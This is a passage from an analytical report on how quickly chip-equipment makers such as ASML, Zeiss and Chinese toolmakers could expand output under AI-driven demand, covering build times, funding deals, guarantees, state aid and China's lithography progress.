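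Those numbers make ASML's statement that it needs no new cleanrooms believable. ASML has not published how many cabins its research machines occupy, but it develops several generations of scanner at once, so it could well have half a dozen cabins to clear.

The estimate would be too optimistic if ASML has already made part of the cut in build time. It may have, because the 22-week figure dates from a few quarters before July 2026. If the average for 2026 is 20 weeks, the year's 65 scanners fill only 25 slots, and building 110 scanners a year would take another seven to nine slots.

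A shorter cycle time also brings forward some deliveries, which can look like lasting growth. Suppose ASML keeps starting 65 scanners a year but finishes each one six or seven weeks sooner. It would ship about eight extra scanners in the year of the change and then go back to 65 a year, because the supply of parts hasn't grown. A few of the extra scanners in 2026 could be deliveries brought forward in this way.

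Growth can last only if suppliers speed up too. Dassen said they were making similar changes to ASML's, and that both ASML and its suppliers had invested earlier in the items with the longest lead times. The growth planned for 2027 and 2028 therefore uses up capacity they have already paid for. ASML has been finding more of this capacity than it expected. In April, ASML (2026) thought it could build at least 80 low-NA scanners in 2027, and by July it planned to build 85.

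### Why the gain cannot continue

To increase output by 30% a year through shorter cycle times alone, a toolmaker would have to cut them by 23% every year. Starting from 22 weeks, it would need to reach 17 weeks after one year, 13 after two, 10 after three and less than 6 after five. To double output every year, it would have to build a scanner in under three weeks after three years.

Some of the work has to happen in sequence, since technicians cannot align a module before installing it, and stability tests have to run long enough to show any drift. If eight of the original 22 weeks were unavoidable, the existing slots could produce at most 2.75 times as many scanners, even with unlimited staff and parts.

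ASML could get closer to that limit by having suppliers and module teams finish and test more of each section before final assembly, so that the scanner needs less time in its cabin. The work would move to another building, which would need its own space, test equipment and technicians.

Cycle times at other toolmakers are harder to find. The equipment supplier that Cohen and colleagues studied needed three to five months to build a tool around 2000, which is close to ASML's range of 15 to 22 weeks. A maker of etchers with a similar cycle time might be able to achieve a gain of the same size. But some toolmakers will already have made the easy cuts, particularly those that compete for orders on delivery dates.

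### Testing less before shipment

Dassen believes ASML can test less without lowering quality and says customers are open to the idea. The risk is that faults ASML would have found in Veldhoven will turn up in the customer's fab, where they take longer to fix.

Skipping a test can still be the better choice when the fault is rare. Suppose a test takes a week and finds a fault in one scanner in 20. Testing a year's output of 85 scanners adds 85 weeks of delay in total. Without the test, an average of 4.25 faulty scanners reach customers. If each repair takes eight weeks longer at the fab than in Veldhoven, the total delay is 34 weeks. In this example, the test saves time only if it finds a fault in more than one scanner in eight.

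A bad batch of parts is more dangerous, because it can put the same fault into every machine. If ASML ships 85 scanners a year and each takes four months to go from Veldhoven into operation, ASML will have shipped another 28 before the fault shows up in the first one. ASML could reduce this risk by fully testing every fifth scanner. That would mean a full test about every three weeks, so only a handful of faulty machines could leave before ASML noticed.

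Testing at the fab also reduces the benefit to the customer. If it adds two weeks to installation, saving six or seven weeks in Veldhoven lets the chipmaker start using the scanner only four or five weeks sooner.

A shortage of people to install scanners could become the next constraint. Figures for routine installations are scarce, and the first commercial High-NA scanner, which took up to 125 person-years to install, is a poor guide. If a low-NA scanner takes a quarter of that, ASML and its customers would need about 600 more engineers for every 20 scanners ASML adds to its yearly output. Extra repairs would also take up these engineers' time. In a July interview, Fouquet said ASML was enlarging its teams to support customers (ASML, 2026).

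### More wafers from each scanner

ASML plans to ship about 30% more low-NA scanners in 2027 than in 2026, but Dassen expects the 2027 scanners to provide about 45% more wafer capacity. Capacity will grow faster than shipments because the faster NXE:3800E and a few of the next model, the NXE:3800F, will replace the last NXE:3600Ds among the scanners shipped.

ASML has raised the 3800E's speed from 220 to 230 wafers an hour. The specification for the 3800F is 260, up from an earlier target of 250. ASML has not given the exact mix, but the one assumed here gives a result close to Dassen's figure.

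| Model | Wafers an hour | Shipped in 2026 | Shipped in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NXE:3600D | 160 | 20 | 0 |
| NXE:3800E | 230 | 45 | 77 |
| NXE:3800F | 260 | 0 | 8 |
| **All scanners** | – | **65** | **85** |
| **Combined wafers an hour** | – | **13,550** | **19,790** |

The number of scanners grows by 31% and their combined throughput by 46%.

Both percentages measure growth in annual shipments, and the world's total EUV capacity grows more slowly. If the original 340 scanners run at 160 wafers an hour, adding the 2027 shipments raises total throughput by 29%. The true figure is probably a little lower, because some of those 340 are already faster models.

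Much of the jump in 2027 comes from dropping the slowest model, which ASML can do only once. If half of the 110 scanners in 2028 are 3800Fs and the rest are 3800Es, total throughput grows by 36% and the number of machines by 29%.

Further gains depend largely on brighter light. A scanner has to deliver a certain dose of light to every part of the wafer, so a more powerful source shortens the exposure. According to *Our business strategy*, ASML first demonstrated a 1,000-watt source in April 2025. The company expects it to allow 330 wafers an hour by 2031. Going from 230 to 330 wafers an hour means cutting the time per wafer from just under 16 seconds to about 11. The source cannot save all of that time by itself, because the machine also has to load, align and move each wafer.

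Going from 230 to 330 wafers an hour in five years is an improvement of about 7.5% a year. If ASML also shipped 30% more scanners each year, the combined throughput of each year's shipments would grow by about 40% a year. New models could slow output, since technicians have to learn to build them. Fouquet said the switch to the 3800F would depend on how mature the design is and how quickly ASML can ramp up production.

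### Upgrades to installed scanners

Chipmakers can get some of these improvements without buying a new scanner. ASML sells upgrades for every version of its low-NA and immersion machines. Fouquet said customers want as many upgrades and new scanners as they can get. New scanners mostly go to the newest processes, while many upgrades raise output in older processes. Upgrades also suit a chipmaker whose cleanroom has no room for another scanner.

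ASML earned €8.2 billion from upgrades and service in 2025 and €8.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Service revenue grows with the number of scanners in use, so these figures overstate the growth in upgrades.

A small improvement adds up across hundreds of machines. In the example above, the world's EUV scanners can process about 68,000 wafers an hour at the end of 2026. Raising that by 5% would add as much capacity as 15 new 3800Es, which is three-quarters of the increase in yearly output that ASML plans for 2027.

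Each upgrade raises a machine's throughput once, so ASML has to keep developing new upgrades. Customers have asked it to develop them faster, and it plans more for 2027 and 2028.

### High-NA scanners as extra capacity

High-NA scanners can also reduce the work needed from low-NA scanners. The finest layers can take three exposures on a low-NA scanner, each with its own mask. Chipmakers have reported that High-NA can print such a layer with one mask and cut process steps from about 100 to 10. Assuming it runs at 150 wafers an hour, a High-NA scanner would then do the work of about two low-NA scanners. It would also reduce the need for etchers and deposition tools.

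It is unclear how soon chipmakers will use High-NA widely. In February 2026, high-volume production was still two to three years away, according to *ASML’s high-NA EUV tech shifts from R&D to production qualification phase* (van Gerven, 2026). But in July ASML quoted an Intel executive who said that qualifying High-NA for some layers had increased the output of Intel's existing tools. ASML still expects to sell only four or five High-NA scanners in 2026.

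A shortage of low-NA scanners could speed up adoption of High-NA scanners, which Fouquet sees as a possible source of extra capacity once they are mature enough. Zeiss makes the optics for the two types with entirely different equipment, so it cannot use idle High-NA equipment to make more low-NA mirrors. For the same reason, building more High-NA scanners would not take optics equipment away from low-NA production.

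## Whether money speeds up expansion

Once ASML has used up the gains from shorter build times, its suppliers will have to install new equipment and train more people. Customers, governments or the toolmakers themselves will have to pay for this in advance. The money can serve four purposes, each of which removes a different delay.

| Use of the money | Delay it can remove |
|---|---|
| Funding research | The wait until a toolmaker can afford its next project |
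| Paying for plant | The wait until a supplier can raise cash for a building or production line |
| Guaranteeing purchases | The wait to see whether a boom will last |
| Buying parts early | The wait for parts after a customer orders a machine |

### The customer investment of 2012

In 2012 ASML asked its largest customers to help pay for research into later generations of EUV scanners and into machines for wafers 450 millimetres across instead of the usual 300. Intel, TSMC and Samsung agreed to put €1.38 billion into this research over five years. They also bought a 23% stake in ASML for €3.85 billion.

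The customers paid €5.23 billion, of which ASML passed €3.85 billion on to its other shareholders. Only the remaining 26% went into research, but that was still €276 million a year, almost half as much as ASML's own research budget of about €590 million.

A slide in ASML's *Form 6-K* (2012), a filing with the American stock market regulator, calls customer funding "not essential as a cash resource" and describes it as a way to share risk and reward. The customers would bear part of the cost if the projects failed and profit as shareholders if the projects succeeded. They got little control in return, since their shares normally carried no votes and every chipmaker would have access to the results.

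EUV still arrived late. In 2012 ASML expected to deliver its first production-ready EUV scanners in early 2013. ASML (2016) expected customers to make their first chips with EUV in 2018. Samsung began production late that year, and TSMC followed in 2019. Some of that gap would have been normal, because chipmakers need a year or more to qualify a new type of machine. Most of the gap came from technical problems, above all a light source that was too weak. Production required about 250 watts, which ASML first demonstrated in 2017.

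The programme had a looser target, which was to speed up the EUV scanners that would follow the 2012 generation. Those scanners were due in the second half of the decade and did arrive then. EUV might have taken even longer without the customers' money, but the 2012 generation fell behind schedule despite €1.4 billion and three committed buyers.

The 450-millimetre wafer project failed. Two-thirds of Intel's €829 million in research funding was for this project, and Intel committed to advance orders for the machines. Brian Krzanich, then Intel's chief operating officer, said in the announcement by ASML (2012) that prototypes could be ready as early as 2015. ASML suspended the work in late 2013 because chipmakers were losing interest, and fabs still use 300-millimetre wafers. One customer's orders were not enough because the makers of etchers, deposition tools and all the other machines would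 also have had to switch to the larger size.

Intel paid 60% of the research money, while ASML (2012) put TSMC's share at €276 million, or 20%. Yet TSMC was making chips with EUV about four years before Intel. Funding a toolmaker's research may also help a chipmaker's competitors, which gives each chipmaker a good reason to leave the funding to others.

### ASML's investment in Zeiss

In November 2016 ASML agreed to buy 24.9% of its supplier Carl Zeiss SMT, Zeiss's chip-equipment division, for €1 billion. It also agreed to support the division with about €760 million over six years, with €220 million for research and €540 million for plant and other supply-chain investments. The €1 billion went to the parent company, so 43% of the total went directly into developing and making optics.

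ASML's support was mainly for developing High-NA optics, which Zeiss could not sell in quantity for years. With the support, Zeiss did not have to carry the whole cost in the meantime. The companies agreed to account for it in the price of the new optics, so it worked partly like an advance payment. The €540 million was slightly more than the roughly €450 million Zeiss had spent on an earlier Oberkochen plant and its equipment.

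ASML had no trouble raising the money. Later that month it borrowed €750 million at 1.625% interest, partly to fund the Zeiss stake (ASML, 2016). The interest came to about €12 million a year.

ASML had promised High-NA scanners for the first few years of the 2020s. Intel assembled the first commercial one in 2024 and was using them in production by July 2026, almost ten years after the Zeiss deal. That is a reasonable pace for an entirely new optical system, but it means research funded at the start of a takeoff would probably produce new machines too late to matter.

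ASML's investment in plant was more useful, because it gave Zeiss High-NA capacity before there was much demand for it. But demand then rose fastest for low-NA and immersion scanners, which are in short supply in 2026, and Zeiss makes their optics on different equipment.

### Orders for 2028 and beyond

The latest commitments are mostly purchase orders, some with down payments. ASML's orders in the last quarter of 2025 were almost twice the €6.85 billion that analysts had expected, according to Bloomberg's *ASML Investors Press Executives on Outlook Despite Bookings Beat* (2026). Some analysts doubted that ASML could expand enough to reach the top of its 2026 sales forecast, but it should now beat that figure by at least €5 billion. RTÉ (2026) reported that ASML was keeping its 2030 sales forecast at €44 to €60 billion, so the company should reach the bottom of that range four years early.

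In July ASML attributed its expansion plans to these commitments, which had given it a clearer view of long-term demand. It already had a significant number of low-NA orders for 2028, which, together with customers' forecasts, were enough for it to start preparing for 110 scanners that year. Dassen said on the results call, transcribed by StatementDog, that ASML had not received such orders two years ahead in many years.

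Fouquet said on the same call that chipmakers were signing long-term agreements with their own customers, which gave them the confidence to expand. A commitment can therefore pass from an AI company to a chipmaker, then to ASML and its suppliers. If one company in the chain gives only a forecast, every company further up has to guess at demand.

Customers' interest in ordering scanners for 2029 and 2030 is weaker evidence of demand than it seems, because they can ask for a place in the queue for free and, when scanners are rationed, can get more by overstating their needs. Non-refundable deposits would show how many scanners they really want.

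The boom also gives an idea of how quickly commitments can raise output. Customers want more scanners for 2027 than ASML plans to build, but the extra capacity it is seeking is for 2028. In MarketWatch's *Chip bellwether ASML says customers are already asking to place orders* (2026), Citigroup analyst Pavan Daswani suggested that investors might focus on whether 2027 capacity could get closer to 90 scanners. Ninety would be five more than planned, or 6%.

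Higher prices work even more slowly. ASML will raise prices from 2027, with the full effect in 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML struggling to keep up with demand for chipmaking equipment*. Dassen explained in July that long lead times delay the effect of any price change. Until ASML or its suppliers spend the extra revenue on capacity, customers just pay more for the same machines. A down payment, by contrast, arrives with the order, early enough to pay for parts.

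### What a guarantee is worth

A promise to share losses can change a toolmaker's decision far more than a loan. In the earlier example of a new hall, building at once meant an extra €150 million if the boom lasted and a €300 million loss if it ended, so the toolmaker waited unless the chance of a lasting boom was above 67%. If a customer agrees to cover *G* million euros of the loss, the toolmaker should build at once when

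*p* × 150 > (1 − *p*) × (300 − *G*)

A guarantee of €150 million lowers the threshold to 50%, and one of €225 million lowers it to 33%. If the customer covers the whole loss, the toolmaker has no reason to wait. A loan for the full cost of the hall leaves the threshold at 67%, because the toolmaker has to repay it even if the hall stands empty.

A guarantee has a low expected cost for a customer that expects the boom to last. If an AI company puts the chance of a lasting boom at 90%, it expects to pay an average of €30 million for a full guarantee. A toolmaker that puts the chance at 50% would value the same guarantee at €150 million. Both come out ahead by their own estimates, so they could agree on a guarantee even if they disagree about whether the boom will last.

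The guarantee protects the toolmaker only if the company that gave it can still pay. An AI company with large debts might fail in the same slump that leaves the hall empty, so a sensible toolmaker would want much of the money in advance.

ASML's payouts to shareholders in 2025 suggested that the company itself has been short of certainty rather than cash. It held €7.6 billion at the end of June 2026. In the second quarter its free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, was €1.3 billion. It spent €1.1 billion on share buybacks and about €1 billion on dividends. Evertiq reported that ASML's profit in the third quarter was €5.0 billion. Even during the weaker years from 2022 to September 2025, ASML bought back €5.9 billion of shares.

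ASML could therefore afford to buy many more parts before customers order the machines. If it bought parts for 20 extra scanners six months early, at an assumed €100 million per scanner, holding them would cost €40 million at 4% interest. If a tenth of the parts turned out to be useless, ASML would lose another €200 million, bringing the total to about 5% of its third-quarter profit. Buying early would save customers months of waiting, but only if the suppliers had spare capacity.

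Outside money would probably help small suppliers most. A company that makes ceramic parts only for chip tools may need cash for a new kiln as well as a promise that someone will buy the parts. ASML could provide the cash from its profits, as it did for Zeiss, but it would have to find out which of its suppliers' suppliers need it, and it may have no contracts with those companies.

### State aid

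The Dutch government's 2024 business-climate plan spends €2.5 billion, much of it in the Eindhoven region, on homes, transport and technical education. ASML cannot easily buy these by itself. But they take years to deliver, so the plan is more likely to help the campus that opens in 2029 than the output planned for 2027. In the short run, the province probably helped more by arranging ASML's nitrogen permit, which cost very little.

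Other governments pay for plants more directly. The American CHIPS Act of 2022 created a 25% tax credit, since raised to 35%, for factories that make chips or chipmaking equipment. Japan covers up to a third of the cost of some plants that make equipment or parts. South Korea has offered grants worth 30 to 50% of a new investment to smaller makers of equipment, parts and materials.

The Korean grants seem the best targeted of these, since they go to companies that may be short of cash. A tax credit for a large, profitable toolmaker may mainly affect where it builds. In 2024 the US Commerce Department turned down Applied Materials' request for help funding a research centre in Silicon Valley costing about $4 billion, but the company went ahead anyway.

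### Where more money stops helping

Takeoff demand may well speed up expansion far more than any of these deals. AI companies could pay every supplier at once, including the obscure ones that hold up everyone else, to build spare capacity, run three shifts and hire twice as many people as it needs. The deals so far have been tiny by comparison, and ASML made its plans for 2027 while still worried about a slump.

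But money can't shorten every part of the schedule. In the earlier estimates, an urgent factory project took 23 months to produce its first qualified machine, compared with 43 for an ordinary one. Money can pay for longer working hours, faster installation and more machines for testing, which account for at most 11 of the 20 months saved. The other nine come from getting land and permits sooner, which depends mostly on governments. With money alone, the project would take about 32 months.

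Paying several companies to attempt the same thing has diminishing returns too. Suppose a toolmaker needs a second source for a difficult part, and each company has a 50% chance of learning to make it within two years. If their chances are independent, funding two companies raises the chance that at least one succeeds to 75%. A third raises it to 88% and a fourth to 94%. The fourth company costs as much as the first but adds only six percentage points, and none of them finishes sooner.

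Scarce skills are even harder to buy. A team of about 40 people builds some of Zeiss's measuring machines. If each of them can train one recruit a year, the team can at most double in a year, however much Zeiss spends. Higher pay might attract experienced engineers from other optics companies, but it would take them away from work on medical devices or telescopes. That could be worthwhile in a takeoff, but only a limited number of people anywhere have worked on mirrors as precise as Zeiss's.

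Money committed at the start of a takeoff would therefore have most of its effect after the first year. Suppose ASML's low-NA output grows by 30% in the first year whatever customers pay, because ASML has already ordered most of the parts. From the second year, commitments allow its suppliers to grow by 50% a year instead of 30%. (The 50% is an assumption, chosen to show the timing.)

| Year | Scanners at 30% growth | Scanners with early commitments | Difference |
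|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65 | 65 | – |
| 1 | 85 | 85 | 0% |
| 2 | 110 | 127 | 15% |
| 3 | 143 | 190 | 33% |

If customers wait until the end of the first year to commit, the faster growth starts a year later, and ASML builds about 165 scanners in the third year instead of 190.

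## China's state-funded toolmakers

Chinese toolmakers already have much of what a takeoff would give toolmakers everywhere: plentiful capital and customers who have little choice but to buy. The state has spent far more than Western customers put into ASML and Zeiss, and foreign export controls have pushed Chinese fabs towards domestic machines. China's two leading makers of etching and deposition tools have grown by about 40% a year. Chinese scanner makers have had similar support but are producing only a handful of advanced machines.

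### Money and guaranteed buyers

China set up its first national chip fund, known as the Big Fund, in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan, and a second in 2019 with about 204 billion yuan. The third, set up in 2024, has 344 billion yuan ($49 billion), according to Reuters' *China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers* (2025). The funds buy stakes in companies, and most of the first fund's money went to chipmakers rather than toolmakers. *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, by the American think tank CSIS, puts total public funding for the chip industry since 2014 at about $150 billion.

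Local governments invest too. A holding company owned by the city of Beijing controls about 42.5% of Naura, China's largest toolmaker, and the first two national funds own another 5.8%. Naura's accounts, published under its Chinese name (北方华创 2026), show how much it relies on outside money. In 2025 its operations brought in 2.1 billion yuan in cash, its investments cost 3.9 billion, and it raised 6.6 billion in new financing. It paid out only 10% of its profit as dividends.

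Capital alone did little for Chinese toolmakers' sales at first. CSIS estimates that they had only 10 to 15% of the domestic market before the United States tightened export controls in 2022, despite eight years of heavy state support. Chinese chipmakers preferred foreign machines. A former Naura employee told Reuters that fabs such as SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, hardly gave domestic suppliers a chance until the 2023 controls left the fabs no alternative.

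The government has since added an unpublished purchasing rule. Three people familiar with it told Reuters that chipmakers seeking approval for new capacity must show that at least half of their equipment will be Chinese. Officials usually reject applications that fall short but relax the rule for advanced production lines, where some domestic tools don't exist yet. Tom's Hardware's *China tells chipmakers to use homegrown chipmaking tools* reports that Chinese companies also cannot make enough lithography machines.

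Even affiliated customers don't always buy as much as a toolmaker expects. Naura forecast that it would sell 2.6 billion yuan of equipment to its parent company and the parent's other subsidiaries in 2025, but it sold them only 1.2 billion. Part of the gap may be because Naura set the forecast high, since the forecast also serves as a limit that shareholders approve in advance.

### How fast sales grew

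Naura's sales rose from about 3.3 billion yuan in 2018 to 39.4 billion in 2025, or 42% a year. Some of those sales came from products other than chip tools, such as electronic components. AMEC, a Shanghai company that mainly makes etchers, grew almost as fast. Its sales rose from 2.3 billion yuan in 2020 to 12.4 billion in 2025, according to Stock Analysis' *Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment Inc. China*.

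| Company | Period | Yearly growth in sales | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naura | 2018–2025 | 42% | 2.0 years |
| AMEC | 2020–2025 | 40% | 2.0 years |
| Naura | 2023–2025 | 33% | 2.5 years |
| All equipment makers worldwide | 2023–2025 | 13% | 5.7 years |
| Naura | first nine months of 2026 | 15% | 4.9 years |
| Applied Materials | quarter reported in August 2026 | 25% | 3.1 years |
| Kokusai Electric (Japan) | quarter to September 2026 | 36% | 2.3 years |
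| ASML | 2026 (forecast) | 36% | 2.3 years |

Smaller businesses grew even faster. Leadmicro, which also makes equipment for solar cells, sold 998 million yuan of chip tools in the first nine months of 2026. 中金在线's *微导纳米2026年三季报* (2026) puts the average growth of these sales at 168% a year over four years, a doubling every eight or nine months. But that rate implies sales of only about 19 million yuan in the same months of 2022, less than the price of one advanced scanner. By 2026 growth had slowed to 90%.

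The same pattern appears within AMEC. Its etcher sales rose by 35% to 9.8 billion yuan in 2025, while sales of its newer thin-film tools rose by 224% to 0.5 billion, according to a broker's note, *刻蚀业务稳健增长、薄膜业务加速放量* (2026). The 35% is a much better guide to how fast an established toolmaker can expand.

Revenue is again an imperfect measure of output, but AMEC also reports how many process chambers it has installed. (An etcher usually has several, each of which processes wafers.) The total rose about 13% in six months, from over 7,800 at the end of 2025 to over 8,800, so AMEC is delivering a lot more hardware and not just charging more for it.

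AMEC has built well ahead of its sales. It already has 600,000 square metres of factory and research space, about eight times the area of Lam's Penang plant, and plans to have 900,000 within about five years. China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026) reports that this should let it produce over 70 billion yuan of equipment a year. That would be more than five times its 2025 sales, with only 50% more space, so AMEC must either have a lot of spare room or expect to use its space far more intensively. It had about 2,600 employees, and its sales per employee are similar to those of leading foreign toolmakers.

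Another toolmaker, Beijing-based E-Town Semiconductor, is putting 1.8 billion yuan into a new factory, according to Yicai Global's *China’s E-Town Reports Solid Third-Quarter Earnings, Unveils USD270 Million Gear Capacity Expansion* (2026).

### Growth by replacing imports

Much of this growth came at the expense of foreign toolmakers. CSIS estimates that Chinese companies' share of the domestic equipment market rose from 25% to 35% between 2024 and 2025. Total spending in China was roughly level, at $49.3 billion in 2025. In a level market, that change in share raises domestic sales by

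35 / 25 − 1 = 40%

This is close to the 31% and 37% growth that Naura and AMEC reported for 2025. On these figures, all of Chinese toolmakers' growth that year could have come from replacing imports.

The shares vary widely by type of tool.

| Type of tool | Chinese makers' share of the domestic market |
|---|---|
| Cleaning and photoresist removal | about 50% |
| Etch and thin-film deposition | about 40% |
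| All chipmaking equipment | about 35% |
| Immersion scanners | close to zero |
| EUV scanners | none |

The first figure comes from analysts quoted by Reuters, and the next two come from CSIS. CSIS thinks the gains mostly reflect sales to fabs making older types of chip. But Naura has also supplied etchers for SMIC's 14-nanometre process and was testing them on a 7-nanometre line in late 2025.

If Chinese toolmakers' sales in China kept rising by 40% a year while the market stayed the same size, they would replace all imported equipment in about three years. After that, their sales could grow only as fast as Chinese fabs' equipment spending, unless they exported more.

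When a chipmaker buys an etcher from Naura instead of Lam, the world's supply grows only if Lam can sell its machine to someone else. In 2024 Lam may not have found another buyer. Under takeoff demand it certainly would, so nearly all of China's added output would increase the world's supply of those tools.

### The slowdown of 2026

Naura's growth slowed just as demand surged. Its sales rose by 25% in the first half of 2026 but by only 1.3% in the third quarter, according to Yicai's *半导体设备企业三季报* (2026), a survey of Chinese toolmakers' results. Sales at Piotech, which makes deposition tools, rose by 1.8% in the same quarter.

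Weak demand is an unlikely cause. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026) reports that higher prices and output raised third-quarter revenue at CXMT, China's leading memory maker, to seven times its level a year earlier. AMEC had over 18 billion yuan of orders in mid-2026, and its delivery schedule for established tools was full into the first half of 2027. The cleaning-tool maker ACM had 88% more orders on its books in September than a year earlier.

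Naura warned that tight supplies of certain materials were putting some deliveries under pressure. It did not say which materials or whether export controls were the cause. The United States had restricted sales of American parts and technology to Naura, Piotech and several other Chinese toolmakers in December 2024, so controls may have contributed. But foreign toolmakers were also expanding quickly in 2026, and some of the same parts may have been scarce everywhere.

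The delay in recording sales could also explain part of the slowdown. Yicai reports that customers typically take three to 24 months to install and validate a Chinese tool, and the maker records the sale only afterwards. A poor quarter can therefore reflect low shipments a year earlier. Brokers blamed Piotech's slow quarter on the comparison with a strong one the year before and on a change in which products customers accepted.

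Other companies kept growing. International Business Times' *ACM Research Stock Rebounds 13% After Steep Post-Earnings Drop* (2026) reports revenue growth of 37% at ACM's American-listed parent. But China's largest toolmaker no longer grows faster than foreign companies. Applied Materials' quarterly sales rose by 25% to $9.12 billion (电子产品世界's *用材料公司发布2026财年第三季度财务报告* (2026)), and those of Kokusai Electric, a Japanese maker of deposition tools, rose by 36% (EconoTimes' *KOKUSAI ELECTRIC Revenue Rises 35.5% on Chip Equipment Sales*). Strong demand let these companies grow about as fast as the Chinese makers did in their best years, without a national fund.

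### Immersion scanners

The main Chinese effort to build immersion scanners is now at Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology, a state-owned company founded in August 2023 with 7 billion yuan of registered capital. Potkin reports in *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* that the company has absorbed teams from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), long China's main lithography company, and from Yuliangsheng, an affiliate of the Huawei-backed toolmaker SiCarrier.

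Aishengna planned to make about five immersion scanners in 2026 and 20 in 2027. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported in July that Aishengna had delivered the first five for testing in fabs. Potkin's source said only that the machines needed more testing and were far from matching ASML's. JPMorgan analysts quoted by Potkin warned that making a few machines is very different from making ones that stay accurate and reliable over thousands of wafers.

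*Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) compares Aishengna's five machines with the roughly 130 that ASML makes each year. Going from five to 20 would be 300% growth, but ASML plans to add about 40 immersion scanners to its yearly output in 2027, twice Aishengna's target. If Aishengna reached 20 and then grew by 40% a year, like Naura and AMEC, it would pass ASML's present output in 2033.

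Low, Turner and Dean (2026) reach a similar date by a different method in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. They use ASML's history as a baseline and expect Chinese immersion scanners that can make 7-nanometre chips to enter large-scale commercial use in the mid-2030s. They count only large-scale production because a machine can print a few working chips years before a fab can depend on it.

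In November 2026, SMEE said that over 90% of the key components in its chipmaking scanners were Chinese and that the machines were moving into volume production, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). The remaining components could still include those that are hardest to make.

Order counts can also overstate progress. Reuters found that Chinese state-affiliated bodies placed a record 421 orders for domestic lithography machines and parts in 2025, worth about 850 million yuan. The average order was about 2 million yuan, or less than $300,000, while an immersion scanner costs tens of millions of dollars, so nearly all of the orders must have been for parts or much simpler machines.

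### The EUV prototype

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had finished a prototype EUV scanner in early 2025. The scanner produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The government wants it to make them by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic.

The project has had ample funding and strong political support. Huawei coordinates thousands of engineers at companies and research institutes. The Shenzhen team includes former ASML engineers, and Reuters' sources said that copying the machine would have been nearly impossible without them. China's wider recruitment drive offered experts help buying a home and signing bonuses that started at 3 to 5 million yuan. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble scanner components while cameras film their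 desks, and they earn a bonus when they succeed.

The prototype also depends on foreign parts. The team salvaged components from older ASML machines, bought others second-hand (sometimes through intermediaries), and used export-restricted parts from Nikon and Canon. This is a sensible way to build one machine, but it can't supply a production line because the number of old scanners is limited.

Optics remain the main weakness. China has struggled to obtain anything like Zeiss's mirrors, which take months to make. A state optics institute in Changchun, which helped get the prototype working, has offered "uncapped" salaries to lithography researchers with doctorates. The offer is good evidence that money has not solved the shortage of these researchers.

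China's light sources are also far behind. In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, unveiled a 15-watt EUV source, whereas ASML needed about 250 watts for commercial chipmaking. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) puts the source three to five years from mass production. Experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can build a commercially viable EUV scanner within ten years.

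ASML had its first working EUV prototype in 2001, and its customers were selling chips made with EUV by 2019. At the same pace, China would reach that stage in 2043, and at twice the pace in 2034. Low and colleagues' baseline, the late 2030s, falls between these dates. China should be faster than ASML because it knows the technology works and roughly how, and it can hire people who have built it. But it has to create substitutes for many of ASML's 5,100 suppliers, most of which were already established companies when ASML needed them.

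Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis is more optimistic. In March 2026, according to Low and colleagues, he predicted that China would have fully domestic deep-ultraviolet machines and "pre-commercial" EUV scanners by 2030. The two forecasts may not conflict, since Low and colleagues estimate that ASML's own EUV scanners were pre-commercial for 13 years.

### Waste and failed projects

China's best-known chip failure is Wuhan Hongxin, a chipmaker founded in 2017 that planned to invest about 128 billion yuan. It acquired an ASML scanner, pledged it as collateral for a bank loan and ran out of money. The local government took over the company in 2020, and it closed without producing a chip. In 2022, anti-corruption investigators detained several senior figures connected with the Big Fund.

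These failures were in chipmaking and investment, and it is harder to tell how much money China has wasted on tools. Progress in lithography has been slow. SMEE was founded in 2002, and Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in South Korea, told Jo that an earlier Chinese deep-ultraviolet machine had caused a stir but did not seem to have reached mass production. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University added that state-backed projects are under pressure to show results, which gives them a reason to publicise prototypes that are far from commercial use.

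State targets have had mixed results. CSIS notes that China aimed to make 70% of the chips it used by 2025 and reached about 30%, but domestic toolmakers beat their own target of 30%. But their growth has become less profitable. Naura's profit fell 2% in 2025 while its sales rose 31%. Li (2026), in *China chip equipment maker Naura posts 25% revenue growth*, reports that research spending and thinner margins continued to squeeze profit in 2026. Naura has been giving large customers discounts to win market share, so its output has probably grown somewhat faster than its revenue.

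Under takeoff demand, wasted money would matter much less. If a third of projects fail, each successful one costs 50% more on average, which buyers would gladly pay. Wasted engineering time is a bigger problem, because separate teams working on the same scanner tie up engineers who are scarce at any price. This may be one reason why Shanghai combined two such teams in Aishengna.

### How far the Chinese growth rates carry over

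China's experience is good evidence that capital and guaranteed demand can quickly expand production of etchers, deposition tools and cleaning tools. Its leading makers doubled their sales about every two years for several years, while also developing new products and persuading sceptical customers to try them. An established company such as Lam would have much less of that work to do, because it could build more of a machine that fabs already use.

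But a small company can grow quickly even if its suppliers grow slowly. Suppose a toolmaker buys 5% of the world's vacuum valves for chip tools. If it doubles its output, valve makers need to produce only 5% more, whereas they would have to double production if every toolmaker doubled. Naura added about $1.3 billion to its yearly sales in 2025. Applied Materials' sales in a single quarter of 2026 were $1.8 billion higher than a year earlier, so its growth puts far more strain on suppliers.

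It therefore seems plausible that Western makers of etchers and deposition tools could grow 40% a year under takeoff demand, but only if their suppliers get the same money and guarantees. The Chinese record offers little support for doubling every year, since only very small businesses, such as Leadmicro's chip-tool division, managed it.

China's slow progress in lithography mostly shows how long it takes to create expertise from scratch. ASML and Zeiss already have that expertise and would only need to spread it to more people, so they would not necessarily be as slow. But given China's pace, buyers in a takeoff could not expect a second source of EUV scanners for many years, however much they paid.

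## Production ramps in comparable industries

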